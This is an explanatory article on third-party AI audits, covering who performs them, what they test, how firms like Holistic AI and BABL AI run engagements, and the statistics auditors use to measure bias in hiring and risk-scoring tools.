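# Third-party AI audits: what they test, who performs them and how regulators use them

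## What is a third-party AI audit?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor compares the system with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Many audits concern systems that help make decisions about people, such as tools that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Auditors most often look for problems with bias, robustness, privacy and explainability. The organisation being audited, called the auditee, usually pays for the audit.

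Some organizations commission an audit to find faults early or reassure customers, while others do so because the law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms.

The idea comes from both finance and social science. In finance, outside accountants check that a company's statements are free of error and fraud. The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) points out that "audit" also refers to a social science method in which a researcher submits inputs to a system and observes the outputs. The two activities are quite different in practice, which causes some of the confusion about AI audits.

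### The four parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it satisfies a set of criteria. This widely used definition appears in ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026).

Suppose a vendor, meaning a company that builds or sells an AI system, offers a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on their applications. A supermarket chain buys the tool and interviews the highest scorers, which makes the chain the deployer. An audit needs a subject, which here is a particular version of the tool as the chain used it for particular jobs over a particular period. It also needs criteria, evidence and a conclusion that the auditor reports to someone.

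The criteria are harder to write than they look. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written by practitioners, most of them at the audit firm BABL AI, calls for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. "The vendor has compared the share of men and the share of women who reached an interview over the past year" meets this standard, but it is a much smaller claim than "The tool treats applicants fairly," which does not meet it.

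Audit evidence can come from tests the auditor runs or from records of tests the auditee ran. Either way, it is normally a sample because, as ISO notes, auditors have limited time and resources. Readers therefore learn little from the conclusion unless they know what the auditor examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, recommends that audit reports state the scope of the work, the level of assurance it supports, the conclusions and the reasoning.

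Many so-called AI audits lack one of these parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on system integration audits, which examine how the components of an AI system work together. Over half of the documents did not specify an auditor role. The review counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and it concluded that most of this work resembles ordinary evaluation more than formal auditing. About two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect an unsettled research field more than the audits paying clients receive.

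### First, second and third parties

If the vendor's own staff examine the scoring tool, that is a first-party audit. If the supermarket chain examines it before signing a contract, that is a second-party audit, because a customer has an interest in the result. Independent organisations perform third-party audits, and ISO gives certification bodies and government agencies as examples.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes firms under contract to the developer as second parties and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract at all. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) separates "external" auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from "third-party" auditors such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022)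 comes close to the opposite view. It defines a third-party auditor as an ostensibly independent party that someone engages specifically for the audit, and says that the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing.

ISO's usage fits the paid service best, since a certification body remains a third party even when the company that wants the certificate pays the fee. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, but they also accept one the auditee pays if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. Readers who see "third-party audit" on a vendor's website therefore can't tell from the phrase alone who paid or what safeguards applied.

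### Audits and their neighbours

A risk assessment differs from an audit, though the two are easy to confuse. Risk assessors ask what could go wrong with the scoring tool, how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. Lam and colleagues distinguish the two by their output. An audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, so that readers can act on it, while a risk assessment ends in an open-ended list of risks in order of priority. A post by the UK government (2021) adds that risk assessment depends heavily on judgement and does not strictly need an independent assessor.

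A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run several systems through it and compare their scores. Benchmarking is a form of performance testing, which the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes as measuring a system against predetermined quantitative requirements. Suppose the scoring tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 84 of 100 sample applications. An auditor could use that figure as evidence, but someone still has to decide whether 84 is enough and whether the sample resembles the applications the supermarket receives.

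In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave, for instance by stuffing an application with hidden keywords. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system is sound, because the red team may not have tried the right attack. Auditors can also use red-teaming if they have a criterion for judging the result.

A certificate is an independent body's written statement that something meets a standard. It often follows an audit, but a buyer who sees only the certificate does not see the evidence and has to find out what the certificate covers. Some certificates cover a product, while a management-system certificate covers an organisation's processes, including its policies, division of responsibilities and records. Organisations can get this second type of certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing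 AI within an organisation. UKAS, the British body that vouches for the competence of certifiers, has been developing accreditation for those who issue it.

In the hiring example, the vendor could deserve its management-system certificate and still sell a tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Its procedures might require a bias review every year, and the certifier might confirm that the review took place without ever running an application through the tool.

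Sources define "audit" differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) explains that ISO uses "audit" for assessments of processes and "evaluation" for assessments of products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) does nearly the reverse, using "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that cover both technology and process. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) uses "audit" for both kinds of assessment, as well as for inspections by regulators and studies of a system's wider social effects. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "audited" alone whether anyone tested the tool itself.

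### What auditors examine

Holistic AI, which sells audits, offers to examine five properties of a system and describes each as a risk. Its definitions are short and close to common usage.

Bias is the risk that a system treats individuals or groups unfairly. Auditors have several ways of measuring it, and a simple one is to compare how often the system selects people from each group. If the scoring tool sends 30 of every 100 women and 31 of every 100 men to an interview, it does well on this measure.

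Efficacy is how well the tool does the job the deployer bought it to do. The supermarket chain might find, a year later, that people who scored 90 work no better and stay no longer than people who scored 60. The tool would then have passed the test for bias but failed the test for efficacy. A lottery would have the same result, because it would select men and women for interviews at nearly equal rates but provide no information about who can do the work. This is a good reason to include efficacy among the properties, even though public debate about hiring tools tends to focus on bias.

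Robustness is how well a system works when its inputs change or someone attacks it. A CV-screening tool is not robust if an applicant's score drops from 82 to 55 when they save the same CV in a different file format. It is also not robust if an applicant can fool it by pasting the job advertisement into the CV in white text.

The privacy risk is that a system leaks personal or other sensitive data. The vendor may have trained the tool on thousands of old applications that include addresses, career gaps and references to illness. An outsider who studies the tool's responses might work out whether a particular person's application was in the training data. Checking the interview rates or the accuracy of the scores would not reveal this weakness.

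Explainability is how far people can learn why a system produced a given output. A hiring tool has poor explainability if the recruiter using it cannot tell a rejected applicant whether their score of 55 came from a missing qualification or a two-year gap in employment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes explainability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. A vendor could publish a full account of how it built the tool and still be unable to explain one applicant's score.

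A system can do well on one property and badly on another. Suppose the vendor replaces its model with a points system that gives one point for each year of unbroken employment and five for each certificate. Anyone can now explain a score, and the file format no longer matters. But if more women than men in the applicant pool have taken career breaks, the new tool may send fewer women to interview than the old one did. An auditor who examined only explainability would report an improvement. Holistic AI's clients can choose an audit of a single property or of all five, so the scope of an audit determines which of these faults it could have found.

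### Uninvited audits and the paid service

Before companies could buy AI audits, journalists and academics were testing commercial systems uninvited, and two of these tests became standard references.

In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The US Attorney General had asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study bias in such scores, but the commission said it was not doing so, and ProPublica did its own study. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It then matched the scores of those awaiting trial to criminal records and checked who had committed a new offence within two years.

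Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of those who were black and 23% of those who were white had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had received a low score. The score looked fairly even between the groups by another measure, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores did reoffend. ProPublica had to match people by name and date of birth, and it found wrong matches in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases, which seems too few to explain gaps of that size. Northpointe, the vendor, disputed the analysis. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the company disclosed the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

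The other case concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first labelled two existing collections of test photographs by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then assembled a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy on these portraits ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which a vendor could have presented as respectable. But the products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

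In both cases the investigators chose the question. In a commissioned audit, the client has a large say in that choice and can leave out a property it would rather not examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating approaches the company has already picked.

Auditors hired by a company tend to get more access to its system than outsiders do. Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs and read the answers, which is black-box access, and ProPublica had the scores but not the calculations behind them. Both could show that errors affected some groups more than others, but they could not inspect the software to see why. A company can give an auditor it hires white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, and can also provide documents and access to staff. It does not have to, and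 Holistic AI acknowledges that the level of access can limit the depth of its audits.

Commissioned and uncommissioned audits differ most in what they publish. ProPublica and *Gender Shades* named the companies and published their figures for anyone to check. A hired auditor normally owes the client confidentiality, and Lam and colleagues report that most auditing efforts publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often for that reason. A commissioned audit may therefore find the cause of a fault, and the company may fix it, without applicants or defendants learning that the fault existed.

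Public testing has continued alongside the paid service. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tests two image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for gender and skin-tone bias. It builds on *Gender Shades* and reports that the vendors named in that 2018 study later updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps in error, especially for darker-skinned women.

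## Who sells AI audits, and how does an engagement run?

The market for AI audits is young, and its size is hard to estimate. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of their contribution to the economy. But assurance includes advice, training and testing software as well as audits, and only 84 of the firms specialised in it, up from 17 in a 2023 government study. The other firms were 225 companies that develop AI, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that mainly use AI in-house. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the assurance market.

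### Kinds of supplier

Some firms specialize in AI auditing or governance, including Holistic AI, BABL AI, Eticas and ORCAA. Eticas started in Barcelona, and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded ORCAA. A specialist firm with data scientists can test a model directly and judge whether the tests suit the client's use of the model.

DSIT cites a study by a group of British regulators in which larger providers tended to audit a system's whole life cycle, while smaller ones tended to offer more hands-off audits of governance. Most British specialists are small, and the UK government reports that small firms especially struggle to find staff who combine skills in machine learning, law and standards.

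Personnel selection consultancies, such as DCI Consulting in the United States, come from the older field of employment testing. Their psychologists compare how often a test selects people from different groups and check whether its scores predict job performance, and they can do the same for AI hiring tools. In the supermarket example, such a consultant could judge whether a minimum score of 70 makes sense for a cashier's job, but would probably need help to find out whether an attacker could extract old applications from the model.

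Accounting firms bring a reputation for independence and long-established rules on evidence. On 3 June 2025 PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI in the United States, which covers the fairness and robustness of a client's systems, the client's data management and the quality of the client's own testing. When PwC UK (2025) launched its version the following month, it separated formal assurance over a client's AI controls from its advisory work and its testing of AI tools. A control is a procedure meant to limit the risks of a system, such as a rule that two managers must approve any change to a scoring tool. An accountant can confirm that two managers approved all twelve of last year's changes without learning whether any change made the scores less fair.

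The large accounting firms have been more cautious about vouching for models. Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in the UK, said neither EY nor its main rivals were ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, as Kissin reported in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (2025). He explained that models change over time and that an audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured failed. The firms have since expanded their services. In August 2026, Deloitte's US assurance leader, Frank Milano, said the firm assesses what a client's AI "actually does", according to Umesh's *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (2026).

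Buyers may also come across a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, but this is not an AI audit. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells an alternative, warns on its *AI Accuracy* page that traditional SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or check it for bias. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the revised criteria to cover AI.

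Certification bodies do much of their work on management systems, but some also test products. The UK government describes a service from BSI, the British standards body, that assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets. BSI uses an ISO standard for measuring bias to keep its methods consistent across audits. Certifiers and accountants overlap. Schellman, for example, is an accounting firm that also issues ISO certificates.

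A newer certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it and also offers insurance for agents. Fieldguide (2026), a software vendor that holds the certificate, says testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios and test its behaviour at least quarterly. The AICPA joined AIUC in an assurance certification in October 2026, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

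Law firms also want to sell AI audits. Matt Holman, a partner at the English firm Cripps, says in Legal Futures' *Law firms look to offer clients AI assurance services* that their audits cover only matters that regulated law firms can safely handle. A lawyer could tell the supermarket whether the law allows it to score applicants automatically, but would need a statistician to measure how the scoring affects different groups.

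### Who commissions the audit and who holds the data

Either the vendor or the deployer can commission an audit. Vendors often want one to show their customers. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* suggests assurance for companies preparing to sell AI products to other businesses, which may ask how the vendor manages risk. It also lists technology and risk executives, boards and internal auditors among those who may want assurance. DSIT found that most users of AI assurance were trying to protect their reputation.

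The choice of client affects what the auditor examines. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA predicts that audits of developers will focus more on how a system functions, while audits of deployers may focus more on governance. This fits the evidence each side has. The vendor in the example has the model, the training data and the development records, while the supermarket knows who applied, what they scored and who got an interview or a job. An auditor the vendor hires for a bias audit therefore still needs the supermarket's records to study real applicants. An auditor the supermarket hires needs the vendor's help to inspect the model, so the supermarket should secure that help in the purchase contract.

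Much of the preparation consists of gathering records. The UK government lists what an auditor may need:

- the system's intended uses and limits
- its inputs and outputs, including training data
- the algorithm and its parameters
- records of how the client monitors, updates and repairs the system
- documents about its management and governance

Few audits need all of this. Some clients withhold material for confidentiality or security reasons, and others never recorded it.

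### An audit by Holistic AI

A large company first has to know which AI systems it has. Lam and colleagues note that many organisations rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms. Holistic AI's *Establish trust in your AI systems* advertises more than 200 completed audits for the consumer goods company Unilever. The supermarket's inventory might include the applicant scorer, a customer chatbot and a program that forecasts demand for bread.

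Holistic AI divides its audits into four steps: triage, assessment, mitigation and assurance. In triage, its staff and the client document the system and assign it a risk level from low to high. The level depends on factors such as the type of AI, its inputs and outputs, and the setting in which the client uses it. The bread forecast would probably be rated low-risk, since a bad prediction wastes some loaves, while the applicant scorer would be rated high-risk because it affects people's chances of getting a job.

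The client also chooses the depth of the work and its scope, which can range from a single area of risk to all five. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls a similar stage "scope negotiation" in the Journal of Accountancy article. By that account, the vendor first considers which risks it is trying to reduce, and this helps determine the criteria.

Suppose the supermarket chooses bias and robustness. In the assessment step, Holistic AI selects metrics and thresholds that suit the tool's outputs and use. Its auditors might find that the tool sends 30% of men but only 21% of women to an interview, and that 6 of 100 sample CVs gain or lose more than ten points when their file format changes. They would call these residual risks, meaning risks that remain in the current system.

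In the mitigation step, the auditors recommend remedies. Some are technical, such as retraining the model to give less weight to career breaks. Others concern people and procedures, such as giving one manager responsibility for the tool or keeping better records of changes to it.

Finally, if the results are good enough and the client has made suitable changes, Holistic AI declares that the system conforms to a standard, practice or regulation chosen in advance. It can also give conditional assurance to higher-risk processes while some remedies are outstanding. The supermarket could receive assurance in March for a tool whose retraining is due in June. This may be reasonable if the report states the conditions and deadlines, but it would mislead anyone who heard only that the tool had "received assurance". The firm that recommends the remedies also judges the result, which raises a question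 about its independence.

### BABL AI's criterion audit

BABL AI instead performs what Lam and colleagues call a criterion audit, in which the client makes claims about its system and submits evidence for them. The auditor checks the evidence against a fixed set of public criteria. The client usually does the testing itself. In *AI Audits*, BABL AI promises that clients for its New York hiring audits need not download software or connect the auditor to their systems.

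The auditor first asks scoping questions about how the system works and what testing the client has already done. The client then submits its documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by examining communication logs or watching an employee rerun a calculation. After these checks, the auditor reaches a final opinion and publishes a report. BABL AI says the process takes two to three weeks on average once it has all the documents, but may take longer if clients have to resubmit some.

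Lam and colleagues wrote audit criteria for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the client's analysis of disparities between groups, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The disparity analysis produces impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The supermarket's ratio for women would be 21 divided by 30, or 0.70.

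The auditor has to ask how the client arrived at such a figure. The client must define the tool, the dataset and the demographic groups, and justify what it counts as a favourable outcome. The supermarket might get a different ratio if it counted people hired instead of people interviewed, and the auditor has to judge which measure is more appropriate. The main criteria require the client to disclose its ratios but do not set a minimum, so a tool with a poor ratio could apparently still pass.

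For governance, the client has to show that someone is accountable for the risk of bias and has carried out those duties. That person must also have enough influence to change the product, so a client can't satisfy the rule with a powerless committee. The risk assessment can reveal problems that comparing scores would miss. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who discovers this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because an analysis that ignores page position may use the wrong measure.

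Lam and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who tests the system directly may offer better protection against rubber-stamping. But they prefer that auditors check the client's work, partly because this is efficient when the client has its own audit team, and partly because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. The second reason is weaker, because a different auditor could review the tests. An auditor who relies on the client's analysis may also miss problems that the client did not look for. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for a firm that sells this kind of audit.

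The two services can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same tool, and both could be right. Holistic AI might report that the supermarket's scorer has a high risk of bias, while BABL AI might conclude that the supermarket measured and disclosed the disparity properly.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Lam and colleagues want audit reports to state a level of assurance, such as reasonable or limited. These terms come from accounting and describe how much work the auditor did to support a conclusion. International accounting rules for non-financial audits define both.

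For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. Suppose the vendor claims that it compared men's and women's interview rates every month last year and investigated every gap above five percentage points. The auditor might recalculate the rates for a sample of months, trace the figures to the original records and read the files on each investigation. The auditor would then state the opinion that the vendor's claim is correct in all important respects.

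For limited assurance, the auditor does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of missing something. The auditor might interview the person in charge, read the monthly summaries and follow up anything odd. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim was materially wrong. In the United States, accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

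Neither level is a guarantee, and a high level of assurance can apply to a narrow claim. The vendor could get reasonable assurance that it investigated every gap even if it closed none of them.

Accountants also sell agreed-upon procedures, which Sensiba offers as a way to gather evidence about a model's performance. The client and the accountant agree on specific checks, such as running 500 applications twice and counting how many scores change. The accountant reports the count without giving an opinion on whether it is acceptable. Holistic AI uses "assurance" for its declaration that a system conforms, but its published account doesn't specify whether this is reasonable or limited assurance as accountants use those terms.

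### What clients do with bad findings

A vendor that receives a bad finding can change its model. The supermarket, which does not own the model, can ask the vendor to correct it, have recruiters read the applications the tool ranks low, or stop using the tool. Some auditors help plan the response. *AI Audit Services*, from the smaller American accounting firm Schneider Downs, lists a corrective action plan among what a client receives.

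Most audits stay confidential, so it is hard to tell how often clients follow this advice. Holistic AI advertises a "50% Risk Mitigation Rate" in its work for Unilever but does not explain how it calculated the figure. A client may also change its evidence without changing its system. When BABL AI's auditors find a document unsatisfactory, the client can submit a new one. Readers who see only the final result won't know whether the new document reports a better test or just describes the old test more clearly.

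A bad finding also creates a legal risk, because a rejected applicant who sues might obtain the audit report and use it to show that the company knew about the problem. Lawyers may therefore want the work to be privileged, meaning the other side in a lawsuit normally cannot demand to see it. In the United States, a company's lawyer can seek this protection by hiring the auditor and using the results to give legal advice. Courts do not always accept this arrangement, and privilege covers confidential communications, not the underlying facts, so the applicant's lawyers could still request the supermarket's interview records and calculate the rates themselves.

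Privilege also conflicts with the other main reason for buying an audit. A company that shows customers a privileged report usually gives up the protection, at least for that report. It may therefore commission a private audit first, fix what it can before the faults do more harm, and then pay for a second audit that it is willing to publish. People who read the second report may never learn what the first one found.

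Audits also go out of date. Holistic AI recommends another evaluation once the client has dealt with the outstanding risks, and New York City requires a new bias audit every year. A fixed schedule may still be too slow for a model that changes often. If the vendor updates the scoring tool in May, the supermarket can't rely on an audit of the April version to know how the new one treats applicants.

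## How does an auditor measure bias?

Auditors of hiring tools usually start by counting whom the tool selects. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, such as an interview. Auditors use these rates to calculate the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the supermarket's scoring tool sends 400 of 1,000 men and 60 of 200 women to an interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. That fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

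The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to National Law Review (2026), the Guidelines require employers to show that a selection procedure with an adverse impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that statute, approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers would remain liable for disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately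 harms a protected group. Auditors therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

An impact ratio of 0.75 means much less if only a few people applied. A common check is the pooled two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the pooled rate, or total selections divided by total applicants. In the example, p is 460 ÷ 1,200, or 0.383. The denominator is 0.038, so z is 0.10 ÷ 0.038, or about 2.7. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance produces gaps that large less than 5% of the time. Chance produces a z at least as far from zero as 2.7 less than 1% of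 the time.

If only 20 women had applied and the tool had selected six of them, their selection rate would still be 30% and the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but z would fall to about 0.9. Chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.875, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

With 200 women, the auditor can conclude that the tool selected women at a lower rate and that chance is an unlikely explanation. This is evidence of adverse impact, a disparity that is large and statistically significant enough to raise a legal question. It does not prove discrimination. The women may have had less of the experience the job requires, or the tool may penalise career breaks that have nothing to do with the job. To tell which, the auditor would have to find out what drives the scores and whether those things predict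 good work. The ratio itself is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 0.60 to 0.94, so the long-run ratio could be above 0.8.

With 20 women, the auditor can't conclude either that the tool disadvantages women or that it treats them equally, because the confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.47. The auditor should report that there were too few applicants to tell, and recommend looking again when more data is available. With numbers this small, the auditor should also use an exact method, such as Fisher's test, because the z-test is only an approximation.

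In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a tool selected 40,000 of 100,000 men and 39,000 of 100,000 women, z would be about 4.6 but the impact ratio would be 0.975. The gap is almost certainly real, but it is small. Auditors should therefore report the ratio, the test result and the number of people in each group. They should also analyse each job separately where they can, since pooling jobs can hide a disparity in one of them.

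### What if the tool only gives scores?

Many tools produce a score or a ranking and leave the decision to a recruiter. If the supermarket interviews everyone who scores at least 70, the auditor can treat 70 as the cut-off. If recruiters look only at the top 50 applicants for each vacancy, a place in the top 50 is the favourable outcome. If recruiters have no settled practice, the auditor can compare how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants.

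The impact ratio at the median score can be misleading if the employer's cutoff is higher. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but 12% of men and 6% of women score above 85. The impact ratio is 1.0 at the median and 0.5 at 85. If the employer only interviews people who score above 85, women are half as likely as men to get an interview.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found this kind of reversal in real job applications. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. When they counted only a 5 as a success, black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When they counted a 4 or a 5, white applicants did better. When they counted a 3 or above, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor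 could have drawn three different conclusions from the same scores, so it is sensible to report the ratio at several cut-offs, including the one the employer uses.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't account for who is suitable. An auditor who knows which people proved suitable can also compare the tool's error rates across groups. In hiring, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable people the tool selects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable people it rejects. If both rates are equal across groups, the tool satisfies a standard called equalized odds.

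These rates are hard to measure in hiring because the supermarket never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down. A score like COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined, is easier to check because court records can show later charges against defendants with low and high scores.

An auditor can also check calibration, which is whether a given score means the same thing for every group. If 60% of men who score 70 turn out to be good workers, 60% of women who score 70 should too. For a tool that gives a yes or no, the closest equivalent is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who prove suitable.

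It seems reasonable to want equal error rates and equal predictive values. But an imperfect tool generally can't have both if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who are in fact suitable. The reason is arithmetic. If p now stands for a group's base rate, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A is suitable and only a fifth of group B is.

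| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable people the tool selects | 400 | 160 |
| All the people the tool selects | 500 | 200 |
| Unsuitable people the tool selects | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable people in the group | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An unsuitable person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as an unsuitable person in group B, even though a selected person is equally likely to be suitable in either group. The impact ratio for group B is only 0.4. To make the false positive rates equal, the vendor would have to accept a difference between the groups in positive predictive value (PPV) or false negative rate (FNR). All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no false positive errors.

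The same arithmetic explains most of the dispute over COMPAS, where a "positive" is a prediction that someone will reoffend. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) analysed a version of ProPublica's data in which 52.3% of black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Putting those base rates into the formula, along with the predictive values and false negative rates that ProPublica reported, gives false positive rates of about 46% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, close to the 45% and 23% that ProPublica found.

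ProPublica stressed the error rates, while Northpointe, the vendor, argued that the score was fair because it predicted about equally well for both groups. Both claims were largely consistent with the data. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate, since a high score could keep them in jail. A judge interpreting a score may care more about whether it means the same thing for everyone. The Uniform Guidelines focus on selection rates, which an employer can calculate without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

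The choice among these measures depends on which mistakes do more harm and who should bear them, which statistics can't settle. It also depends on whether the base rates can be trusted. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, then arrest records exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and a score perfectly calibrated to those records will repeat the exaggeration. In hiring, managers' ratings of their staff can be skewed in the same way. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice, because a client who can pick afterwards will often find one that the tool passes.

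A vendor can also improve a fairness measure by making its tool worse. One way to equalise error rates is to give each group its own cut-off. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tried this on prediction tasks built from US census data. Separate cut-offs narrowed the gap in error rates between combined race and sex groups by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the group the model served worst. On a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes, the losses were smaller, at 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for that group. Researchers call this levelling down, and a report that gave only the narrower gap would make it look like progress. US employers could not use this method for hiring tests, because federal law has barred different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991.

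### Missing demographic data

All these measures require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, and clients often don't have complete records. The most direct solution is to ask applicants. Employers usually make the question optional and hide the answers from recruiters, but some people still decline to answer, and they may differ from the people who answer.

A small number of missing answers can change the impact ratio considerably. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 men and 200 women, 100 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. The ratio would be 0.52 if those 20 were all men and the other 80 all women, and 0.98 if it were the other way around. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who leaves these people out and reports 0.75 is assuming that they resemble the other applicants.

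Auditors can also infer people's race from their names and addresses. Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are black and half are white, and that black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Together, the surname and address give a 75% probability that the applicant is black. The auditor can add up these probabilities across all applicants instead of assigning each person to a single group.

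This works better for large groups than for individuals, and errors can hide a disparity. Suppose the true selection rates are 40% for white applicants and 30% for black applicants, but a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the auditor will measure rates of 38% and 32%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail. If the tool itself uses addresses, the mistakes may be related to selection, and the measured disparity could be too large or too small. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported data, so they watched the applicants' interview videos and recorded the race and gender they perceived. This avoids guessing from addresses, but their perceptions can still be wrong.

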